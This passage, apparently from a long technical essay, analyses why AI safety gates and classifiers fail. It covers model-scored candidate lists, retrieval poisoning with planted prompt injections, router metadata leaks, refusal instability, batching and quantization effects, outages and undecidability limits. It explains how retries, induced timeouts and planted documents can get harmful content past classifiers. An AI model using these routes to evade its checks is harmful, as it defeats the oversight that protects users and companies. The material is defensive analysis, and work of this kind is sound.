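A scoring model provably cannot suppress a candidate if the set of candidates is complete before scoring begins and the process that generates the set does not depend on the model. This is because the model only outputs a score for each candidate, and a low score does not delete anything.

The system they tested probably does not meet the second condition. Its candidates came from calls to a language model, and every experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, so the same model apparently generated and scored the candidates. Each list had only three candidates for five possible decisions, so it left out at least two. Code then automatically picked the candidate with the highest score, so anyone who controls the ranking can determine the decision.

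The experiments provide little evidence about omission. The complete design decided 90.9% of 300 artificial cases correctly, compared with 42.2% when the model only had the policy in its instructions. But the answer key came from threshold rules much like the design's own fixed rules. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González expected decisions to become more sensitive to a case's wording when they returned candidate generation to the scoring model. Instead, the share of decisions that changed with the wording fell slightly, from 26.0% to 23.7%. That measure would not detect a missing option, and no human reviewers took part.

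A version with a human reviewer would still have to account for the reviewer's limited attention. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz list ordering and emphasis among the ways to influence a person without changing the options. If a busy reviewer accepts the top item 70% of the time (an invented figure), the model's choice of top item determines the outcome in most cases. If the reviewer reads only the first ten of 200 options, the other 190 are effectively excluded.

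Code can limit this by shuffling a short list, so that each of five options comes first a fifth of the time regardless of the model's scores. The reviewer then loses the benefit of the ranking. For a long list, code could let the model fill nine of the ten places and draw the tenth at random from the remaining options. With 200 options, each one the model passed over would have a 1 in 191 chance of being seen. That chance is small for a single decision, but over many decisions reviewers would probably notice if the random option was often better than the model's choices.

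### What certified retrieval proves

Some research offers mathematical certificates for "retrieval" in a different sense: how a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. The model gives each earlier piece of text an attention weight, which controls how much that piece influences the next word. It calculates these weights using a stored list of numbers, called a key, for each piece. Compressing the keys saves memory but changes the weights.

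Ge (2026), in *HCC+*, studies how much they change in a system where the weight of key j depends on its distance dⱼ from the current query:

Wⱼ = [1 / (dⱼ² + ε)] / Σₘ [1 / (dₘ² + ε)]

Ge's main result concerns a query that matches one key exactly. If compression moves that key by less than √(ε/10), where ε is a constant between 0.00001 and 0.001, the key's weight stays within 0.1 of its ideal value of 1, apart from an extra term that is negligible only in the limit.

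The extra term can be large. With ε = 0.001 and 100,000 other keys at distance 1, an exact match gets only about 1% of the weight before any compression. The proof also leaves out a geometric factor, about 31 in Ge's example, so the compression would have to be much finer than stated. A second result, for attention spread over many keys, holds only with high probability, although Ge describes both guarantees as deterministic.

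Even a flawless version of this theorem would show only that a compressed model gives nearly the same weights as the uncompressed one, not that those weights reflect relevance. If the original gives the safety notice too little weight, the certified copy will too. A buyer who sees "certified retrieval" in a product description should ask what quantity the certificate bounds.

### When some of the documents are planted

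Permission filters also let through harmful text that the user is allowed to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that such text includes prompt injections, which an attacker with no special access can plant in an ordinary document.

A voting scheme can tolerate a limited number of planted documents. The model answers the question from each retrieved document separately, and code takes the most common answer. Suppose at most m documents are planted. Replacing them with genuine ones would change at most m votes, and each changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by at most two. So if the lead is more than 2m, the same answer would have won without the planted documents. With ten documents and at most two planted, the lead must be more than four, so a result of seven votes to two is safe but six to three is not.

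The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The attacker controls at most m of the retrieved documents, which is doubtful if anyone can upload hundreds of near-copies.
- The model's answer from one document does not depend on the others and is repeatable.
- Planted documents do not alter the scores of genuine ones, as they could in a keyword search.
- One document is enough to answer the question.

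The haulage quote fails the last of these because it combines a floor plan with a list of machines. Voting also protects only against a change of answer, so if most of the genuine documents are out of date, it protects the wrong answer. If four files suggested that any lorry can use the loading bay and only the safety notice forbade it, the notice would be outvoted, because code that discounts any small minority cannot distinguish a planted document from a single correct one.

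*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. The largest group tested whether systems resist manipulation or attribute answers to the correct sources, but most of the 118 studies used attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

### What a router's choice reveals

Models also select other models, as when a router sends each request to a cheap model or a strong one based on the request's content. Hard limits can be applied first here too. In Sharma and Shah's design, before the ranking starts, code rejects any provider that would break a rule on authorisation or data location. But the choice among the permitted models can still reveal what the request was about.

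*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) examines the records of eleven routing products and cloud platforms. At least six can record which model handled each request and who sent it, even when the customer has switched off content logging. An employer who reads such a log sees names, times and models, but not the questions.

Chen then ran routers on 1.7 million real chatbot requests and compared sensitive requests with others of similar length. RouteLLM, a router set to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model, sent it harassment and self-harm requests 19 percentage points less often than requests of similar length. It sent medical requests 31 points less often and sexual requests 10 points more often. The medical figure is the least certain because another model labeled the medical requests, and only about 70% of its labels were right.

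One decision gives an observer a modest clue. Let p₁ be the share of medical requests that go to the strong model and p₀ the share of other requests. The chance of correctly telling a random medical request from a random other one, with ties decided by a coin, is:

½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₀|

Chen measured a raw gap of 30.8 points before matching for length, which gives an accuracy of 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Chen also tried to identify people who ask medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests. Using twenty RouteLLM decisions per person, Chen could distinguish them from people who never ask such questions 71% of the time, short of the 75% target set in advance. A router that sorts requests by subject revealed far more, at 92%, though Chen considers that an upper estimate. When a router keeps personal data local, as ComplianceGate does, the log of destinations is nearly a list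 of the classifier's labels.

Some obvious defences fail. Chen tried forcing each person's requests to split evenly between the two models. The router chooses freely for the first request in each pair and must send the second to the other model. After an even number of requests, an attacker learns nothing from the total, but every odd-numbered entry in the log is still the router's free choice. An attack using only those entries was right 73% of the time after 20 requests.

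A better defence groups requests of similar length and, within each group, sends the same share of every topic to the strong model. It removed the gap on real traffic and lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark by at most 0.2 percentage points. However, it requires the topic of each request. Accurate topic labels removed the whole gap, but labels from a lightweight classifier removed only about half of it.

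Code has to choose the model without looking at the content to guarantee that the choice doesn't reveal the topic, whatever any classifier outputs. It could use one model for everything or pick one at random, but the company would then lose most of the savings a router is meant to provide. Deleting the model's name from the log would keep those savings, but the bill may still show which model each person used.

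## What happens when the model runs worse in service than in testing?

A gate that doesn't use model output keeps its guarantee however badly the model runs. If a gate instead compares a model's score with a fitted threshold, it has only a measured failure rate, which applies to the setup in which the company measured it. For example, the office assistant could follow the rule "email only the addresses that the employee has approved for this task", which needs no model, or "send only files that the classifier scores below 0.5", which depends on one.

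| What goes wrong | Approved-address rule | Score threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling gives a different output on each run | Same verdict on any given email, though the drafts vary | A file may get a different label on another try |
| The provider changes how the model runs | Same verdict, though the drafts may be worse | Scores shift, and the miss rate can rise without any error message |
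| A component stops answering | Same verdict, if there is a draft to check | There is no score, so the gate must deny, allow or wait |

A worse drafting model can still attach the wrong file to an email for an approved address. The address rule never covered that mistake.

### The same request, twenty times

Because of random sampling, a model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it on the next try. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label.

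Some of those changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. The average fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers were counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they were counted as refusals. The labelling model also added noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B had 81 requests with mixed labels, even though its five responses were identical for at least 9 of them.

Most of the instability occurred where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. "Confidential" is probably closer to copyright than to self-harm in this respect. The four models are small and no longer recent, so the rates may not hold for larger ones.

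A statistical bound can still hold when a classifier samples its outputs at random. If the company tests its classifier once on each of 1,000 files, at the temperature it uses in service, the measured miss rate includes the variation from that sampling. The test and service temperatures have to match. In Larsen's tests, the average share of requests that got mixed labels across five seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

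Retries are a bigger problem. If a classifier samples its verdict and blocks a certain file 95% of the time, an agent that submits the file 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). In Larsen's data, the model complied in at least one of 20 responses for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, or 13%. For half of those 454, an attacker would need two tries or fewer on average, though they include requests that the model usually answered.

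Code can prevent this by storing the first label and reusing it, as the office assistant does. It can also read the score directly from the model's probabilities instead of sampling it. An attacker can still change one word in the file and have it classified again, so the code should also limit the number of attempts. Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the label more consistent, though it can still be wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of all 20 responses in 92.5% of cases, and the majority of ten responses matched it in 97.8%.

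*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes running each test prompt many times to estimate a failure rate per response. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but Broadwater warns that temporary faults in the service can affect many runs together, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. If all the runs take place during one period of light use, they test the system only under those conditions, however many runs there are.

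### How other users' requests change the output

Even at temperature 0, a model's output can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together to make better use of the chip. Much of the model's work is long sums, and the size of the batch can affect how the software divides each sum among the chip's cores, which changes the order in which the chip adds the numbers.

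The order of addition matters because computers round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds a 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

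The rounding differences inside a model are usually tiny, but they can change which word it picks when two are almost tied for first place. The rest of the answer then builds on that word. Users cannot control this, because the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests.

Rounding might lift a score of 0.49999 to a threshold of 0.5, but it is very unlikely to lift a score of 0.38 that far. A classifier that writes out its reasoning first is more sensitive to rounding, because one changed word early on can lead to a different verdict.

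*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes a refusal. In the first tests, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0, automatic scoring found that 0.51% of answers to safety prompts changed label, compared with 0.14% of answers to general test questions, which suggested that batching affected safety in particular. One reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, since many of the others were the same refusal in different words. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%.

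Further tests on 15 models found no general shift towards unsafe answers. Labels changed about as often on safety prompts as on general ones, and 159 changes were from compliance to refusal, compared with 81 in the other direction. Rates of change ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The models whose wording changed most under batching also changed their refusals most, so operators can use wording changes as an easy first check. A separate experiment tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and 28 of the 31 changes it found were towards unsafe answers.

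A rate of 0.16% is low, but what it means for the office assistant depends on which files it affects. The following limit always holds:

miss rate in service ≤ miss rate in testing + share of confidential files whose label changes

Suppose batching changes the label on 0.16% of the assistant's 10,000 daily messages, which is 16 messages. Only 100 of the 10,000 are confidential, so if all 16 changes fell on confidential messages, the miss rate could rise by 16 percentage points. This is very unlikely, but a rate measured on all traffic cannot rule it out, so the company should measure the changes on confidential messages.

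Engineers can remove the effect with batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, though it may run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such code to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Kadadekar tried a similar option in another such program, vLLM, on 55 cases that had changed label before. With the standard code, 22 of them changed label again. None did with the batch-invariant code, and every answer stayed the same word for word. This is better evidence than 55 trials without a change would normally be, because the code removes the cause of the changes. However, the test covered only one type of chip and one software version, and a change in either can alter the output again.

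Batch-invariant code makes a classifier consistent but no more accurate, so it would still miss the warehouse memo every time. The practical benefit is easier monitoring, because when a healthy system always gives the same file exactly the same score, any difference is a sign that somebody has changed something.

### Smaller weights, fewer refusals

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the quantized model runs on cheaper hardware. Every weight is then slightly wrong. These errors are the same on every request, so they can push the scores of a whole class of files in one direction, whereas batching moves scores up and down a little from one request to the next.

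Engineers often check a quantized model by testing the quality of its answers. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether this check can replace a safety test, using 51 combinations of six models and various storage formats. In nine combinations, answer quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points, while the share of harmful requests refused fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows four of the nine. GPTQ and AWQ are two common methods of rounding weights to 4 bits.

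| Model and method | Change in answer quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The nine included seven of the 11 combinations that used GPTQ or AWQ, but none of the 16 that used the three most precise of the other reduced formats. Quality and safety were positively related in some models and negatively related in others, so no general correction is available. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled a large part of the answers, and the verdict didn't change for any of the ten combinations. The largest models tested had about 7 billion weights, and larger ones may tolerate rounding better.

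Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, found the same mismatch in medicine. When Qwen2.5-7B was quantized to 4 bits, its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 1.7% in relative terms, while its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%. The refusal rate went from 37.3% to 30.7%, which is about 30 fewer refusals on 450 requests. The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model started at 29.7% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, so its accuracy could not fall much further. But the model also lost only 1.2% on MedQA, a second exam, where it started at 59.6%, so the contrast between accuracy and refusals is probably real.

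The effect varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B refused slightly more at 4 bits, although Twagirayezu and Mitra suspect that their keyword-based scoring caused the increase. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% on the multiple-choice tests.

If a gate uses a fitted threshold, its old bound no longer applies once the classifier is quantized. If someone could prove that quantization moves no score by more than a fixed amount δ, the company could lower its threshold by δ and still catch every file it caught before. Neither study offers such a proof, and the drops they report are large enough that δ is unlikely to be small. The company therefore has to refit the threshold on the quantized classifier and then test it on new files.

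### When a component stops answering

On 3 September 2026, several of the largest AI services failed within hours of each other. According to Monitor's Slovenian article *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), Anthropic had problems from 15:23 to 18:16 local time and OpenAI had them from 16:43 to 18:55, so their problems overlapped for about an hour and a half.

Suppose the assistant's classifier is down for three hours, during which employees send 1,250 of the day's 10,000 messages. If the gate fails open, about 12 confidential messages leave the company, compared with the usual two in a whole day. If it fails closed, it refuses about 1,240 harmless messages. By the cost rule for refusals, failing closed is better if a leak is more than 99 times as bad as a false refusal. An email system can also hold each message until the classifier is back. This leaks nothing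 extra and only delays the messages, but it wouldn't help the emergency doctor, who can't wait.

These figures assume that outages are unrelated to what people send. But an attacker can wait for an outage, or cause a timeout by submitting a file too long for the classifier to finish reading. A gate that fails open then gives no protection against these attackers.

A safeguard can also be missing without any outage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A rule about timeouts would not have helped, because a classifier can only time out if it is called. A gate can guard against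 this by denying any request that lacks a record of the classifier having checked it. Comparing the daily number of requests with the daily number of classifier verdicts would also reveal the gap.

Many companies plan to switch to a rival provider during an outage. If two providers are each down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If their failures coincide, that could rise to as much as 44 hours. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) argues that rival services rely on the same few cloud and network companies, and that users leaving one service may have overloaded the next. Both explanations are only plausible, because none of the companies gave a clear public cause. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model kept working while Opus returned errors, so a weaker model from the same provider may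 have been the better backup that day.

A weaker model is a reasonable substitute for drafting emails, since the gate checks the draft in the same way. It is riskier as a substitute classifier. The threshold of 0.5 belongs to the first model's scores, and Besanson's fitted thresholds ranged from 0.28 to 0.95 even within one model. The backup needs its own threshold and its own test. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two models' miss rates and f the share of files that the backup handles:

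overall miss rate = (1 − f) × m₁ + f × m₂

If the main classifier misses 0.8% of confidential files, the backup misses 5%, and the backup handles 2% of files, the overall miss rate is 0.88%. That average is fine for accidental leaks. But an attacker who can tell when the backup is running can exploit its 5% miss rate, so a company worried about attackers should use 5% as its bound.

A system can also switch to a weaker model when nothing has failed. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic, describes a developer who typed "hi" in Claude Code and saw the safety classifier move the conversation from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. A company that has tested only the newer model should record which model produced each answer.

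### Thirty days with a routing fault

*A postmortem of three recent issues* says that Anthropic's service got worse in the summer of 2025 because of three separate, overlapping faults, and that the company never lowers quality because of demand.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault starts sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers |
| 25 and 26 August | Two more faults arrive with software updates |
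| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation after a growing number of complaints |
| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share the load makes the routing fault more common |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the update that had put stray foreign characters into answers |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys the first fix for the routing fault |

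The routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix, and users complained for most of August before Anthropic began to investigate. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The third fault sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. It was especially hard to find because it happened only with certain batch sizes and could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

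Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a later drop in quality to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write shorter answers. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

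None of these changes touched the model's weights, so a customer checking the model's name and version would have seen no difference. Some staff were also using a different build from the public one. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files from her own records and found evidence of the decline, which showed that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, after less research.

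Anthropic describes both episodes as a loss of quality and gives no figures for refusals or misclassification. According to Anthropic, the 2026 changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not its API, the interface other companies' programs use to call its models. A classifier that used the API would therefore have run as before. The 2025 faults did affect the API, so a company that used Sonnet 4 as its classifier that August could not have relied on its earlier miss rate.

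### Which checks detect drift, and which restore a bound

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines an assurance claim for a fixed version, configuration and environment. By that definition, a bound measured in June does not apply to a system that has changed by August until somebody tests it again. Some checks reveal that the system has changed, and others produce a new bound.

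| Check | What it reveals | Does it give a valid bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the model version, weight format, software, prompt and threshold | Nothing, but it keeps planned changes out until someone has tested them | It preserves an old bound if nothing else changes |
| Run the same known files through the live system every day | Faults that affect those files | No |
| Compare the number of requests with the number of verdicts | A safeguard that did not run | No |
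| Test new labelled files on the exact serving setup | A higher miss rate | Yes, for that setup |
| Have a person check a random sample of live decisions | Any common fault, including one that comes and goes | Yes, for the average over the period sampled |

Pinning is least effective with a hosted model. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and through several cloud platforms, and a customer who pins a model's name does not choose the chip, the batch size or the route. A company that runs its own classifier can keep all three constant.

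Running the same test files every day takes little work and can detect small changes. Suppose the company keeps 100 known confidential messages, of which a healthy classifier misses two. It misses the same two every day, so a third miss suggests that something has changed, even though one more miss in 100 new messages would be weak evidence of a fault. Comparing the classifier's scores gives an earlier warning, because they can drift from 0.9 to 0.6 before any label changes. But running the same 100 messages for 30 days is not equivalent to 3,000 independent trials, and it will not reveal a fault that affects only other kinds of file.

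A rare fault like Anthropic's in early August is harder to catch. If it affects 0.8% of requests at random, the chance that at least one of 100 test messages reaches a faulty server is 55% (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). If the company sends all 100 in one conversation that stays on one server, the chance is 0.8%. The company should therefore start a new conversation for each test message and send the messages at different times of day.

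The average would barely reveal the fault. Suppose the fault raises the miss rate from 2% to 10% on the requests it affects, which raises the overall rate only to 2.06%. To have a good chance of noticing, a company would need more than 700,000 confidential messages from before the change and as many from after it. This is one reason to compare individual scores. The provider is also better placed than its customers to find such a fault. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

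Providers' public notices are a useful extra, but they are often vague. In *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, OpenAI at first said only that it was investigating a potential issue. Customers could not tell from this whether answers were slow, missing or wrong.

To restore a bound on the miss rate, the company has to test the system as it now runs, using files with known answers that were not used to set the threshold. A run of 299 confidential files without a miss would again support a limit of about 1%. Kadadekar gives the same advice for refusals and suggests testing quantization before batching, because quantization has a much larger effect. The files should go through under ordinary load, since a test on a quiet night does not cover the busiest hour.

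The gate also needs a rule for the time between an alarm and the new test. The safest rule is to treat every label from the suspect classifier as "unknown" and hold outgoing files, while the approved-address rule and other fixed limits keep working. Faults also need to be caught quickly. If a fault affects every request and raises the miss rate from 2% to 10%, eight more of each day's 100 confidential messages leak. Over 30 days, that adds up to 240 extra leaks, compared with about eight if a daily check catches the fault.

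## Could a better rule or classifier remove the limit?

A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but some limits would remain however good it became. A classifier cannot use information it never receives, and no program can answer certain questions about every other program. Another difficulty is that people disagree about what words like "harmful" cover.

### Limits that more data or information can remove

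A stronger model might detect that the warehouse memo describes a closure, and no theorem rules out a very low miss rate on such memos.

Some apparent limits come only from small samples. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) calibrated 23 AI judges to miss at most 5% of the malicious instructions in a set taken from AgentDojo. Every judge got a threshold that blocked everything. The set had only 35 malicious instructions, and each calibration used about half of them. The conformal rule requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of misses, n is the sample size and α is the target miss rate. With a sample of 18, even zero misses gives 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% target. More examples would solve this for any of the judges.

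Missing information is a harder limit. A press release is confidential the day before publication and public the day after, but its text is the same. A classifier that reads only the text must refuse 90% of the published releases to stop 90% of the unpublished ones. Ray generalizes this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. For any given information and miss rate, there is a lowest possible rate of false refusals, and no rule or combination of models using the same information can go below it. Giving the classifier the publication date would solve the problem for press releases.

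### Will this script ever send a file?

Many agents work by writing short programs and running them. Suppose the office assistant's model submits a script, and a gate must decide from the code alone whether the script will ever email the payroll file to an outside address. A trial run may not be enough to tell, because a script that has sent nothing for an hour may still send the file later.

Consider a script with two steps, where M is any program that only calculates:

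1. Run M on the input w.
2. Email the payroll file to an outside address.

The script sends the file if M finishes and never sends it if M runs forever. A gate that judged all such scripts correctly could therefore determine whether each possible program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If a program D could, someone could write a program G that runs D on G's own code. G would run forever if D predicted that G would finish, and stop if D predicted that it wouldn't, so D would be wrong about G.

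Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to behaviour in general. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. Rice's version concerned the results that programs return, but a script can send a file without ever returning a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version for actions. The theorem also applies to a gate built from a language model, because a language model is a program.

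No known check can determine whether some short, readable scripts are safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that can easily be adapted to an office setting. A script goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and sends the payroll file if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The script is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

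### The finite-rulebook theorem

Instead of predicting what each script will do, a gate could rely on a long list of rules and demand evidence that a script satisfies one of them. Pérez-Acle's main theorem shows that this cannot work for every program either. It uses three definitions:

- A norm divides all programs into permitted and forbidden ones, according to what an observer can see them do.
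- A certificate is a finite piece of evidence about a program. A fixed verifier V checks it and always finishes.
- A checkable rulebook R is a finite text that covers every program p for which some certificate c passes the check, written V(R, p, c) = 1.

For example, a certificate showing that a script sends the payroll file can be the number of steps the script takes to send it. The verifier runs the script for that many steps and checks whether it has sent the file. This check always finishes, but searching for a valid certificate may go on forever.

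For the norm "never send the payroll file", the proof that no rulebook covers all the safe programs and no unsafe ones has four steps:

1. For any M and w, write the two-step script above. It is safe exactly if M never finishes.
2. Suppose the rulebook existed. Trying every certificate in turn would then eventually confirm each M that never finishes.
3. Running M eventually confirms each M that does finish.
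4. Doing both at once would always produce an answer, which would solve Turing's problem. So the rulebook cannot exist.

A rulebook of unsafe programs can be complete because the step count proves each violation, but neither rulebook can be complete for the two other norms that Pérez-Acle studies.

| Norm | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
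| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

In the last case, a program that has answered a thousand requests may fail on the next, and one that has not answered yet may just be slow.

Adding rules still leaves some safe programs that the rulebook cannot clear. For any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a script that searches for a certificate clearing the script itself, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Clearing the script would therefore be a mistake, so the rulebook never clears it, the search never succeeds, and the script is safe. The script is only a fixed number of bits longer than the rulebook's verifier, however long the verifier is. An engineer could add a rule that clears this script, but there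 would be another such script for the enlarged rulebook.

The theorem applies only if the scripts can express any computation with no fixed time limit, the norm concerns their behaviour rather than their text, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. If scripts are limited to T steps, a gate can run each one in a sandbox and observe its behaviour. But Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some scripts, so in the worst case reading the code is no faster than running it.

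### Two results on randomness

Language models usually sample their answers, so it is natural to ask whether chance helps. Pérez-Acle proves two results about gates that flip coins.

Suppose a gate flips coins to decide which programs to admit, and must have no chance of admitting a forbidden program and some chance of admitting each program it is required to admit. Every admission happens after a finite number of flips, so a deterministic gate can try every finite sequence of flips and admit the program once any sequence leads to admission. This never admits a forbidden program, because any such sequence would have given the original gate a positive probability of admitting it. The coin flips therefore give the gate no more power than a deterministic gate that may never reach a decision on some programs.

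The other result allows errors but requires a randomised classifier to be right with probability at least two-thirds on every program. A deterministic program could then work as follows:

1. For s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, simulate s steps of the classifier with each of the 2ˢ possible sequences of flips.
2. Calculate what share of the sequences has produced each answer so far.
3. Return the first answer whose share exceeds one half.

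Suppose a randomised classifier were right with probability at least two-thirds on every program. The right answer's share would rise towards at least two-thirds and so eventually pass one half, while the wrong answer's share could never exceed one-third. Waiting to see which answer passes one half would therefore decide the norm for every program, which is impossible for the three norms in the table. So every randomised classifier falls short of two-thirds on some program. The same limit applies to a majority vote over many samples, because the vote is itself a randomised classifier.

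### Accuracy on real cases

These theorems do not limit how accurate a classifier can be on the programs a company actually receives. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, some finite list of outputs accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted outputs on that list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. This proves only that such a guard exists, and someone would still have to classify the outputs on the list.

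Language models are already good at predicting whether programs halt. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, asked models whether each of 2,328 C programs would always finish. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 for programs that finish and 0.97 for those that may not. But when it correctly said that a program might run for ever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. A gate that requires evidence would gain little from the other correct answers.

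Hard cases also seem to be rare among random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while running them for 128 steps missed none. But an attacker can write a script that waits until step 129 to do anything unsafe.

A gate can also refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that the gate needs only a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. Linux, for example, admits extensions to its kernel, the core of the operating system, only if it can prove them safe. This approach can refuse many safe programs. Among all possible toy programs with five internal states, a rule that admitted only those without the forbidden operation in their code accepted 47% of the safe ones.

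### A language with 36 possible actions

Restricting what a script can express can make the question decidable. Suppose the company limits the assistant to a scripting language with one command, *send(file, recipient)*. A script is a list of at most 20 commands, with no loops or conditions. The file must be one of three types (floor plan, machine list or opening hours), and the recipient must be one of 12 listed firms. A person can mark each of the 36 combinations of file type and recipient as allowed or forbidden.

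The gate checks a script against the rules by looking up each line in that table, which takes at most 20 lookups. It always applies the table correctly, even if an attacker wrote the script. No command accepts the payroll file's type, so the file cannot leave as long as its type is recorded correctly. If a classifier assigns the types, the guarantee again depends on the classifier being right. The restriction also stops the assistant from sending a photograph or writing to a thirteenth firm.

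A less severe restriction allows any calculation but limits how a program can affect the outside world. In McCann (2026), *Intent-Driven Computing*, a program can only produce "intents", which are finite records of a proposed action and its target. A gate checks each intent before the action is carried out. Rice's theorem does not apply, because the gate checks a finite record instead of predicting the program's behaviour. However, this means that nobody learns in advance whether all of a program's actions will be allowed. A script may send two permitted emails and then have the third refused, which leaves the job half done.

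A compiler can do part of the checking before the program runs. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), an agent writes code that builds a bibliography. The code can sort and filter entries freely, but the one command for writing to the file accepts only entries fetched from a trusted database. The compiler rejects any program that contains the ordinary file-writing command, even in a branch that would never run, so it rejects some harmless programs.

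*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for secrets. Classified documents arrive in a wrapper, and the agent's code can process the contents only with functions that cannot access files or the network. The warehouse memo would get no wrapper, because it is labelled "public".

The language of the rules needs restricting too. Ray shows that if a policy's counters only go up, and the policy compares them only with fixed numbers, as in "at most £500 a day to any recipient", a program can check in advance whether the policy ever forbids anything. If policies can use two counters that also go down and can be tested for zero, no program can make this check for every policy. A gate could still enforce each rule, but engineers would have no general way to find rules that never take effect.

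### Filters that do less work than the model

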